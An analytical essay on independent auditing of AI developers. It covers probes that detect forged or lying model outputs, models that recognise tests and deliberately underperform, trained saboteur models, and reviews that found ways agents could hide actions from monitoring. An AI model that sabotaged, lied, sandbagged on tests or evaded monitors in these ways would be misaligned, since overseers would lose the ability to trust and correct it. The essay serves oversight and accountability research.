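An audit at Anthropic succeeded under easier conditions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and compared them with two that had no such training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting scenarios. A researcher then had two hours to examine the results, and correctly judged whether each of the five models was a saboteur. Random guessing would get all five right about 3%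 of the time.

Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it by averaging the scores and summarising thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. An evaluator who receives only averages from a developer could miss similar evidence, so the agreement should let evaluators read the worst-scoring transcripts in full.

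These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The researcher also had a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, so an outside evaluator would probably start out knowing less about the tools and the models.

### What access, queries and computing power can buy

Goyal and colleagues used simulated audits to measure the value of access more systematically. In each of their three experiments, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the evaluator's job. They then gave it different amounts of information about the model being examined.

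A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Hidden layers are those between the input and the final answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the answer. Higher levels added first the scores or probabilities behind the answer, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the answer.

A company could forge its model's answers during an audit. For example, when an evaluator submits a loan application that a bank's model rejects, the bank could return the "yes" that the model gave to a very similar one. The researchers recreated this kind of fraud with 1,500 small models that gave yes-or-no answers.

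They measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen forged answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power, because a "yes" looks the same whichever application it belongs to. Adding the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by an average of 0.08, the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer works directly on the input, so it probably retains more information about which application the model actually processed.

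These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although it includes runs with very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. The experiment also assumed that the hidden-layer readings really came from the substituted application, and a developer that forged those as well would be harder to catch. The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by running the model directly, provided it is the right model, instead of accepting answers that the developer passes on.

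To measure unfair treatment, the probe in this experiment estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. Given a large enough probe, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an evaluator with enough answers can estimate it from those alone.

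**Lies.** For the last experiment, the researchers used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered questions about whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to tell which replies were lies. Its average AUROC was:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
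| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. An evaluator could therefore ask for a single layer and get nearly all the benefit, while the developer would reveal much less about its model than by sharing more layers.

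Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, which also continued to benefit from deeper layers. Auditors may therefore need more access for some developers' models than for others.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra transcripts often made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because they fitted the probe too closely to the lies it was trained on.

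### How far these experiments generalise

The reason yes-or-no answers can't expose a forgery also applies to much larger models, so that finding will probably hold beyond the experiment. The exact gains are unlikely to carry over, because the models that produced the forged answers took only five numbers as input and had fewer than 1,000 adjustable parameters. A frontier model has far more parameters, and its developer could forge its answers in many other ways.

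The language models were closer to real ones in size, but they lied because they had been told to. The probe may have partly learned to detect the effect of that instruction, which would be absent in a model that deceives its developer to protect its own goal. The fall to 0.67 is a better guide than the 0.99 to what an evaluator should expect.

Even a good lie detector would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare enough. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 80% of lies while wrongly flagging 2% of honest replies. It would flag 8 lies and about 200 honest replies, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. The evaluator could use the flags to decide which transcripts to read first, but a flag would be poor evidence that the model had lied.

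Because the most useful kind of access depends on the question, the agreement should name the question before it fixes the access.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

All these methods assume that the evaluator has the right system to test. For years, American regulators carefully tested Volkswagen's diesel cars and accurately measured their emissions in the laboratory, but the cars polluted far more on the road.

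In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving three diesel cars on American roads. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road.

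Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run the full emission controls only then. For more than a year the company blamed technical problems, and it recalled cars to update their software. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the test-detecting software.

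The cars would have passed further laboratory tests too. The researchers found the discrepancy because they measured the same cars in ordinary use, with equipment that Volkswagen didn't control. The regulators could then make the company explain it because they had the power to keep its cars off the market.

An AI developer can also submit a different version of its model for testing from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. This put it in second place. But Meta had submitted an "experimental" version optimised for conversation rather than the one people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

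Meta had disclosed in its announcement that the version was experimental, so this case was much milder than Volkswagen's. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh of Cohere Labs, part of a Meta competitor, later reported that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. A complete register of tests would have shown outsiders how many attempts preceded the published score.

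An evaluator can check whether the developer substituted a different model for the released one by asking the tested model and the released product the same questions. If the tested model refuses 95% of 200 dangerous requests but the product refuses only 80%, the difference is far too large to be chance, and the developer has to explain it. The evaluator should query the product through an ordinary account that the developer can't connect with the evaluation, and the audit agreement should permit this.

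The comparison works only for models that outsiders can use. For an internal model, the evaluator has to test the version that the developer's own agents run on, with the same tools and permissions. The developer can give the evaluator access through the same route its staff use, so nobody has to prepare a special copy.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. During training, for example, OpenAI's o3 came to mention over 20% of the time that it might be in a test. That rate misses any occasion when o3 recognised a test without mentioning it. The model dates from 2025, and current models could be better at recognising tests.

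A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide an ability. Charnock and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments* that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model in the autumn of 2026, can deliberately underperform on tests without alerting monitors built to catch this. The model did so when prompted, so the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord.

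*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that if models can tell when they are being tested, a lack of observed failures is no longer strong evidence that they are safe. It proposes that evaluators with white-box access train a probe to tell from a model's internal signals whether the model is in a test or in ordinary use. If the probe keeps doing better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently in tests.

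A positive result would not prove that the model uses this information. People also know when they are taking an exam, and most are no less honest afterwards. But the result would give the evaluator a reason to rely less on good behaviour in that test.

Evaluators can also make tests more like real work. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied how easily automated coding tests could pass for real use. Giving the agent that ran the tests instructions, tools and code from real deployments raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the less realistic tests. However, this result covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and models might hide other kinds more carefully.

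Only a developer can supply most of these materials, so a test's realism also depends on the evaluator's access. An evaluator who must write imitation company documents will probably make mistakes that a model could detect. A developer could instead provide old projects with customers' data removed.

Examining transcripts of the model's real work is the closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. If a model cheated on 1% of test tasks but 6% of similar real ones, the evaluator would know that the test understated the problem, whether or not the model had recognised that it was being tested. Evaluators still need tests for the most dangerous situations, because these rarely arise in real work.

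### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, METR tested safeguards in Anthropic's own systems. According to METR (2026), David Rein, the employee who did the testing, had substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and Anthropic's staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout.

METR judged that none of the newly discovered weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring severely undermined the main claims in the company's published sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. Some had been fixed by the time METR described the work that uncovered them.

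The placement divided the work sensibly. As an outsider, Rein was willing to try things the engineers hadn't, and the engineers shared knowledge that would have taken him months to acquire. Feedback from staff can also steer an evaluator, at least towards familiar problems. An evaluator can guard against this by writing down some targets before speaking to anyone.

The placement also left behind materials for later tests, including transcripts in which agents carried out covert attacks. Whenever Anthropic changes its monitoring software, it can run the new version on the same transcripts to see whether the software catches more or fewer of the attacks. A later evaluator could do the same. Anthropic shouldn't use the transcripts to tune the software, because the software could then get better at catching those attacks without getting better at catching others.

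One person working for three weeks could cover only part of the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account doesn't mention assessing what happened after the software raised an alert. The exercise also couldn't establish how many weaknesses remained, because the total can't be estimated from one evaluator's findings.

A second evaluator working separately would make it possible to estimate how many weaknesses both had missed. Suppose the first finds eight weaknesses, the second finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second found half of the first one's eight, which suggests that its six are about half of all the weaknesses, for a total of about 12. Together they found 10, so about two probably remain. If the lists had only one weakness in common, the estimated total would be 48, with 35 still to find.

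When two evaluators test a system independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many weaknesses it has, including those neither found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are so obscure that both evaluators are likely to miss them, but being able to make it is still a good reason to let two organisations examine the same system for a few weeks before they compare notes.

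### Conduct and decisions

A test can show that the monitoring software raises an alert within seconds, but the person responsible may not read it for days. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated two later stages of its monitoring, in which software summarises the alerts and people review them.

Evaluators can test some of this conduct with a drill. They could send 20 realistic but harmless alerts through the live system over a month, telling only one senior person at the company. If nobody responds to five of the alerts within a day, the evaluators have learned something about the staff and their workload as well as the software. The senior person must be able to stop the drill if it distracts people from a real incident.

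Drills work for routine tasks. They can't recreate a meeting a week before a major release, when a safety researcher asks for a delay and an executive has promised the product to customers. Everyone in a rehearsal would know that no money was at stake. To learn how the company makes such decisions, the evaluator has to attend real meetings, read their records or ask people who were there.

A test also can't reveal what the company already knew. Suppose evaluators find the same hole in two developers' monitoring software. One developer's engineers didn't know about it, while at the other, somebody reported it a year ago and a manager decided that fixing it would take too long. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI executives had heard warnings about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face. Testing the software in those months might well have exposed the gap, but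 it wouldn't have shown that executives had been warned.

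## Deciding what may be published

METR and Redwood Research carried out two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the public learned far more from one than from the other. One review covered the Hugging Face attack, and the published report describes in detail what the agents did and thought. In the other, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the software that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

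The subject explains part of the difference, since a detailed guide to evading the monitoring software would be dangerous to publish. But the evaluators had also agreed to different terms. What evaluators may publish is a separate question from what they may discover, and it is best to settle it before anyone knows how embarrassing the findings will be.

### From silence to a full report

The developer and the evaluator can agree to publish nothing, so outsiders never hear about the evaluation. This may suit a first trial of a new method, but it also lets a developer commission several private evaluations and mention only the ones that went well.

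Readers learn little from a bare statement beyond the fact that an evaluator was involved. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of the models it has examined, the key finding for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". Readers can't tell from that alone whether Apollo had too little time, too little access or doubts about its own tests. Publishing the statement is still better than silence, because nobody can claim that Apollo cleared the model.

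A summary adds the main conclusions. Readers of the summary on OpenAI's monitoring learn that the software had serious holes, that OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, and that METR and Redwood had not verified this. But they can't see most of the evidence, so they have to trust the evaluators' judgment of how much the findings matter.

A detailed report lets readers check the reasoning. After the investigators of the Hugging Face attack described their methods in detail, readers on LessWrong criticised the choice of AI model for the analysis, which they could not have done from a summary.

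An agreement can combine these options. Engineers might get every technical detail, the board a full report without the code, and the public a shorter version. The evaluator should write the conclusions first and use the same wording in all three versions, so that shortening the public one doesn't soften them.

### Corrections to the draft

Evaluators make mistakes, and often only the developer's staff can spot them. METR sent the four companies a draft of the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, one week before the planned release. METR described this as a notice, not a request for approval, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

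After feedback from OpenAI, Greenblatt and his co-investigators corrected errors in their report on the Hugging Face attack and also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

Changes in emphasis can matter as much as changes in fact. If an evaluator moves a finding from the first page to an appendix, the report is just as accurate, but many readers will never reach the finding. Readers can also miss a finding if the evaluator replaces "staff ignored the alerts" with "there were opportunities to improve alert handling".

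Evaluators can ask the developer to put all its comments in writing, then sort them into errors, secrets and preferences. They should correct the errors and negotiate over the secrets, but they can ignore the preferences. Publishing how many changes of each kind they made would not harm a developer that had asked only for corrections. A developer that still objects to the wording can publish a reply.

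### Redactions

A redaction removes true information, so what remains can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose evaluators find that staff left 14 of 50 serious alerts unread for more than a day. If the developer redacts the figures, the report will say that staff left "some" alerts unread, and most readers will probably imagine two or three.

OpenAI had a broad right to redact the Hugging Face report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can see where the original wording is missing. They also negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe the redactions.

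The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had a similarly broad right to redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those redactions in the text.

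METR said it objected only to redactions that seemed important, to protect its relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices are understandable for a pilot, but a customer choosing between two of the companies would have wanted those comparisons.

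### Attestations

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only with an attestation or independent proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further term that allows Apollo to say if OpenAI has declined to attest and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may misremember an event or repeat a rumour. A formal confirmation is much stronger evidence than a casual remark, and OpenAI would find it harder to deny later.

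A company will confirm good news more readily than bad. Suppose evaluators hear 20 important statements from staff, ten favourable to the company and ten unfavourable. The company confirms all ten favourable statements and four of the others, and the evaluators prove two more. Readers will see all ten favourable statements but only six of the unfavourable ones.

The evaluator could publish how many attestations it requested and how many the company declined, with separate counts for favourable and unfavourable statements, so that readers can see whether the company declined unfavourable ones more often. The agreement also needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which a missing reply counts as a refusal. Otherwise the company could keep its refusals out of the count by not replying.

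### The right to leave

An exit clause can keep readers from learning that an evaluation took place. METR let the companies in its Frontier Risk Report leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left before that point, readers would not have known.

The companies could withdraw after METR had written each of them a private report, so a company could learn how bad the findings were before deciding whether the public would hear of them. Suppose ten developers join such a review and three have a serious problem. If two of those three read their private reports and leave, the public will see serious problems at one of eight developers (12.5%) instead of three of ten (30%).

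METR offered the silent exit to protect its working relationships and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". To their credit, all four named companies stayed to the end. A stricter clause might have kept some of them from joining.

A later agreement could let developers withdraw without any announcement until the evaluators begin work. After that, the evaluator would announce any withdrawal and its date, but not any findings. A developer with an innocent reason for leaving could explain it, while one that had just seen an unfavorable draft would have to consider that the date might suggest why it left.

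### Comparing the terms

The three engagements differ most in how much they let the evaluator tell readers about what is missing:

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer may redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
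| Who controls the conclusions | METR | The investigators, after feedback from OpenAI | Apollo |
| What readers learn about redactions | Only those that METR considers highly relevant | An agreed description where possible, and whether anything else important is missing | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| What staff say | No special rule described | No special rule described | Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof |

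As written, Apollo's terms are the best of the three. 24 Ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë* reports that Apollo also considered it essential to be able to explain the terms and limits of its work publicly. The terms forbid OpenAI from redacting a finding because it is unfavourable, but outsiders can rarely prove that this was the motive. Nearly every unfavourable finding about an internal model contains something confidential, and OpenAI may redact the evidence for a conclusion even when it leaves the conclusion in.

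When a developer wants to withhold a finding, evaluators can test its motive by checking whether it publishes the same kind of information when the results are flattering. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that its monitors caught around 90% of known cheats in one test. If an outside evaluator measured 60%, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that such figures were a trade secret.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring had weaker terms than any of these. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

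### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their tasks and readers differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | The public, through two reports |
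| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The public, after redaction |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | The public, after redaction |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers, and later the public |

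Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. OpenAI also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The first report will cover the claim about training, and the second will cover the other three. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

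According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The limits on what Apollo may see therefore resemble the limits on what it may publish. Limits on access do more damage, because Apollo can at least describe the effect of a redaction if it has read the redacted evidence.

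Goodfire, by contrast, writes mainly for the engineers who will use its findings to fix problems, and a confidential report may serve them better than a public one. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Whether or not he is right, the public shouldn't count Goodfire as a fourth independent check on OpenAI.

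### Whether this is employee-like access

OpenAI calls the four agreements a first phase. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to ITPro, OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, but those commitments are much weaker than the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

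Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but concludes that the agreements don't fulfill the promise.

The terms support the critics on this point. An employee studying the safety of OpenAI's models would not normally be confined to agreed claims, models and dates, or to colleagues on an approved list. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Transluce said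 its assessment does not involve access comparable to an employee's.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said that evaluators have the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

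The disagreement matters because Apollo's first claim is about training in general. If a model goes through three training runs and Apollo sees only the largest, Apollo might find that this run did not reward subversion, but one of the others could have. Nightingale, the safety research group, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

As written, OpenAI's list of materials is close to what Apollo Research wanted for its training-run assessments. The dispute is over how much of the training those materials cover.

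Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't say who is right. Such disputes would be much easier to judge if the two sides kept a shared log of what the evaluator asked for, when it asked, what the developer provided and the reason for any refusal. If the requests themselves are secret, the two sides could still publish how many were granted and how many were refused for each reason.

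Meinke's complaint also shows why the right to discuss the terms is valuable. Readers of Apollo's eventual reports will know to check how much training Apollo examined. Without the complaint, they might have learned of the issue only from a paragraph on limitations, if at all.

### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers have serious reasons, including security, to limit what evaluators publish. A description of the weakness that let OpenAI's agents hide their actions could help an attacker. Future models might also be trained on it and learn how to evade monitoring. Apollo Research likewise shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical, because some of its research could be dangerous if misused.

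Another reason is trade secrets. Rivals could use a model's raw reasoning to learn how its developer trained it or to train their own models. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the discussions said companies also worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion include having staff watch embedded teams and preventing evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second measure would be manageable for individuals, but there are too few good evaluators to apply it to whole organisations.

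Legal exposure gives lawyers another reason to keep documents away from evaluators. California sued OpenAI in the week that the company announced its four agreements, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A candid report by an evaluator could become evidence in such a case.

Security risks, trade secrets and legal risks justify different restrictions. A security risk usually ends when the company fixes the weakness, so the redaction can end then too. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days before they publish, and evaluators could use a similar deadline, with extensions for flaws that are unusually hard to fix. Evaluators can often report results without revealing trade secrets, for example by stating how often a filter fails but not how it works. Legal risk can justify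 leaving out a lawyer's advice, but it is a poor reason to leave out what the AI agents did.

The same information can be both a secret and evidence of danger, a third person told Reuters, and such information causes the hardest arguments. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to the two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

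Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that only new evaluators would need its approval to publish. That arrangement is much like the first of the three tiers it described soon afterwards. Extending trust gradually is reasonable, but it means that a new evaluator has to satisfy the company before it can freely publish findings the company dislikes.

OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The public summary of the monitoring review came out nine days after the Reuters report, under terms that did not allow such disclosure. METR and Redwood had done the work over the summer, so the terms may reflect an older practice.

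### Making the gaps visible

Evaluators have to leave some secrets out of their reports, but they can help readers see what is missing. The simplest way is to mark every redaction and give a reason, such as "unfixed weakness" or "customer data". Occasionally the mark itself would reveal the secret. In those cases, the evaluator can mention the redaction at the end of the report instead.

Readers can't tell a trivial redaction from an important one by the marks alone. A report might have 60 black bars, 59 hiding file names and one hiding the number of times an agent escaped. The evaluator also needs to say whether each important redaction makes the conclusion look stronger, weaker or no different.

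METR's statement that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions applies only to those conclusions, which were about risks across the industry. Withholding the name of a company with poor monitoring might not affect them, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know which company it was. Evaluators should name the questions that the redactions leave unanswered as well as the conclusions that they leave intact.

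A second evaluator could check the redactions without seeing the whole case. Suppose a report has 60 redactions and 12 are unjustified. If the second evaluator picks ten at random and reads the missing text, it has about a 91% chance of finding at least one of the unjustified ones. A developer that expected this check would probably be more careful about what it removed.

Apollo plans to list the questions it could not assess, which helps readers account for evidence that evaluators never saw. The list should also give the reason for each gap, because "we had no time to examine internal use" and "OpenAI refused to show us internal use" should affect a reader's judgement differently. The list can't include problems that the evaluators never thought to ask about. A developer may be content with a report that marks every difficult question "unable to assess", so somebody with power over the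 developer has to treat that result as unfinished work.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* notes that reporting habits vary because evaluators have different roles and interests. A common format would make reports easier to compare and a missing section easier to notice. It would also save each evaluator from having to negotiate to include that section.

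### Taking a finding to the board or the government

Sometimes a redaction hides a danger that somebody outside management needs to know about. The evaluator then needs a way to report the danger without publishing the secret. The board committee in the White House Accord could receive such reports, ideally straight from the evaluator, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks.

A board can read the full report and order managers to act on it. Its members can keep trade secrets confidential, so the usual grounds for redaction don't apply. But they may share management's interest in avoiding a scandal, particularly before the company sells shares to the public. If the board does nothing, the evaluator needs someone else to report to.

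American law gives financial auditors a route of this kind. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company that managers haven't dealt with may have to report it formally to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor, even after resigning, must send its own report to the commission. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in that report.

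Suppose an AI evaluator finds that agents can hide their actions from the monitoring software, and the developer agrees to fix the weakness within 30 days. If the evaluator returns and finds the weakness unfixed, it would tell the board committee, which would have a week to act. After that, the evaluator would report to a government body named in the agreement. It could also publish one sentence saying that it had made the report, which would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. If the danger is immediate, such as agents already attacking another company, the evaluator should be able to warn the government at once.

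None of the agreements described here appears to include such a route for reporting to a government body. It would need an explicit exception to the confidentiality clause. One contract that Reuters has seen bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and a cautious lawyer might read a similar clause as covering reports to officials too. The government body would need staff who understand the finding, secure systems to store it and the power to make the developer respond. UK AISI has the expertise but can't compel a company to act.

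The agreement can reserve escalation for dangers that could cause deaths or major damage, and require the evaluator to tell management first unless that would make the danger worse. These limits would help answer developers who object that evaluators would escalate every disagreement and that staff would stop talking to them. An evaluator that misused escalation would also soon lose the cooperation it depends on, so it is more likely to escalate too rarely than too often.

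## Judging what a clean report is worth

A clean report lists no serious problems within the audit's scope. The company may have no such problems, or the audit may have missed one. How much the report should reassure a reader depends on the audit's detection probability, the chance that it would have found and reported a serious problem if there was one.

Before a reader can learn of a problem, it has to fall within the scope and still be visible when the evaluators look. They then have to notice it and report it. Suppose the chances are 70%, 80%, 70% and 90%, each for problems that got past the previous step. Out of 100 problems, 70 are in scope and 56 of those are still visible. The evaluators notice about 39 and report about 35:

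0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 35%

Each of the four chances seems fairly high, but together they mean the audit misses almost two problems in three. The figures are illustrative, and readers of a real report would have to make their own guesses. Even rough guesses are useful, because making them requires thinking about each step separately.

### Estimating the four chances

A reader can judge the report's scope by comparing its conclusion with the list of what the evaluators examined. Brundage and colleagues describe two ways in which an accurate finding about one part can mislead readers about the whole company. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once other software links many of its actions together. A company may also protect its public product well but guard the model's weights poorly, so that a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's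 safeguards.

However, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds many sources of variation to the results. Evaluators who examine more without getting more time may overlook more of it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. This makes the scope clear, but a developer can offer only the claims it expects to pass, so readers should also look for missing claims. A claim can also be broader than the evidence for it, as may happen with Apollo's assessment of OpenAI's training.

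What outsiders can see depends mostly on timing. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, according to The Straits Times. The public summary came out on 22 October, so it described the system as it had been three months earlier. Problems can also become hidden before an audit starts if later training has taught a model to stop writing down its suspicious reasoning.

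The chance of noticing a problem is the hardest of the four to guess, but an auditing game can give a useful rough estimate. Evaluators who find six out of ten planted faults probably notice about 60% of faults of that kind, though with only ten faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

A test can look thorough and still miss serious problems. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour test that the company ran before making the model available in its agentic tools. Specialists from three fields ran about 12 kinds of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The test did not catch the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in other ways.

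How likely evaluators are to report what they noticed depends on the terms for redactions and withdrawal. Readers can judge those terms only if the evaluators are allowed to describe them, as Apollo is at OpenAI.

### From detection to belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a problem after a clean report. The reader starts with a "prior", the probability they would have given before reading it. Suppose the prior is 20% and the audit detects 35% of such problems:

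1. Out of 100 companies like this one, 20 have the problem and 80 do not.
2. The audit reports the problem at 7 of the 20 (35%) and misses it at the other 13.
3. The 80 companies without the problem all get clean reports, assuming no false alarms.
4. In total, 93 companies get clean reports, and 13 of them have the problem.
5. The probability that a company with a clean report has the problem is therefore 13/93, or about 14%.

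After weeks of work, the report has lowered the probability only from 20% to 14%. If the audit detected 90% of problems, it would miss only 2 of the 20, and the probability after a clean report would be 2/82, or about 2.4%.

For a prior *p* and a detection probability *d*, the probability after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The prior matters as much as the audit:

| Prior | Audit detects 35% | Audit detects 70% | Audit detects 90% |
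|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14% | 7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 39% | 23% | 9% |
| 90% | 85% | 73% | 47% |

A sensible prior is based on what evaluators have found at similar developers. METR found new weaknesses in the internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a reader might give a 90% chance that another developer's monitoring has a weakness nobody there knows about. If an audit that detects 35% of such weaknesses then produces a clean report, the reader should still put the chance that the evaluators missed one at 85%.

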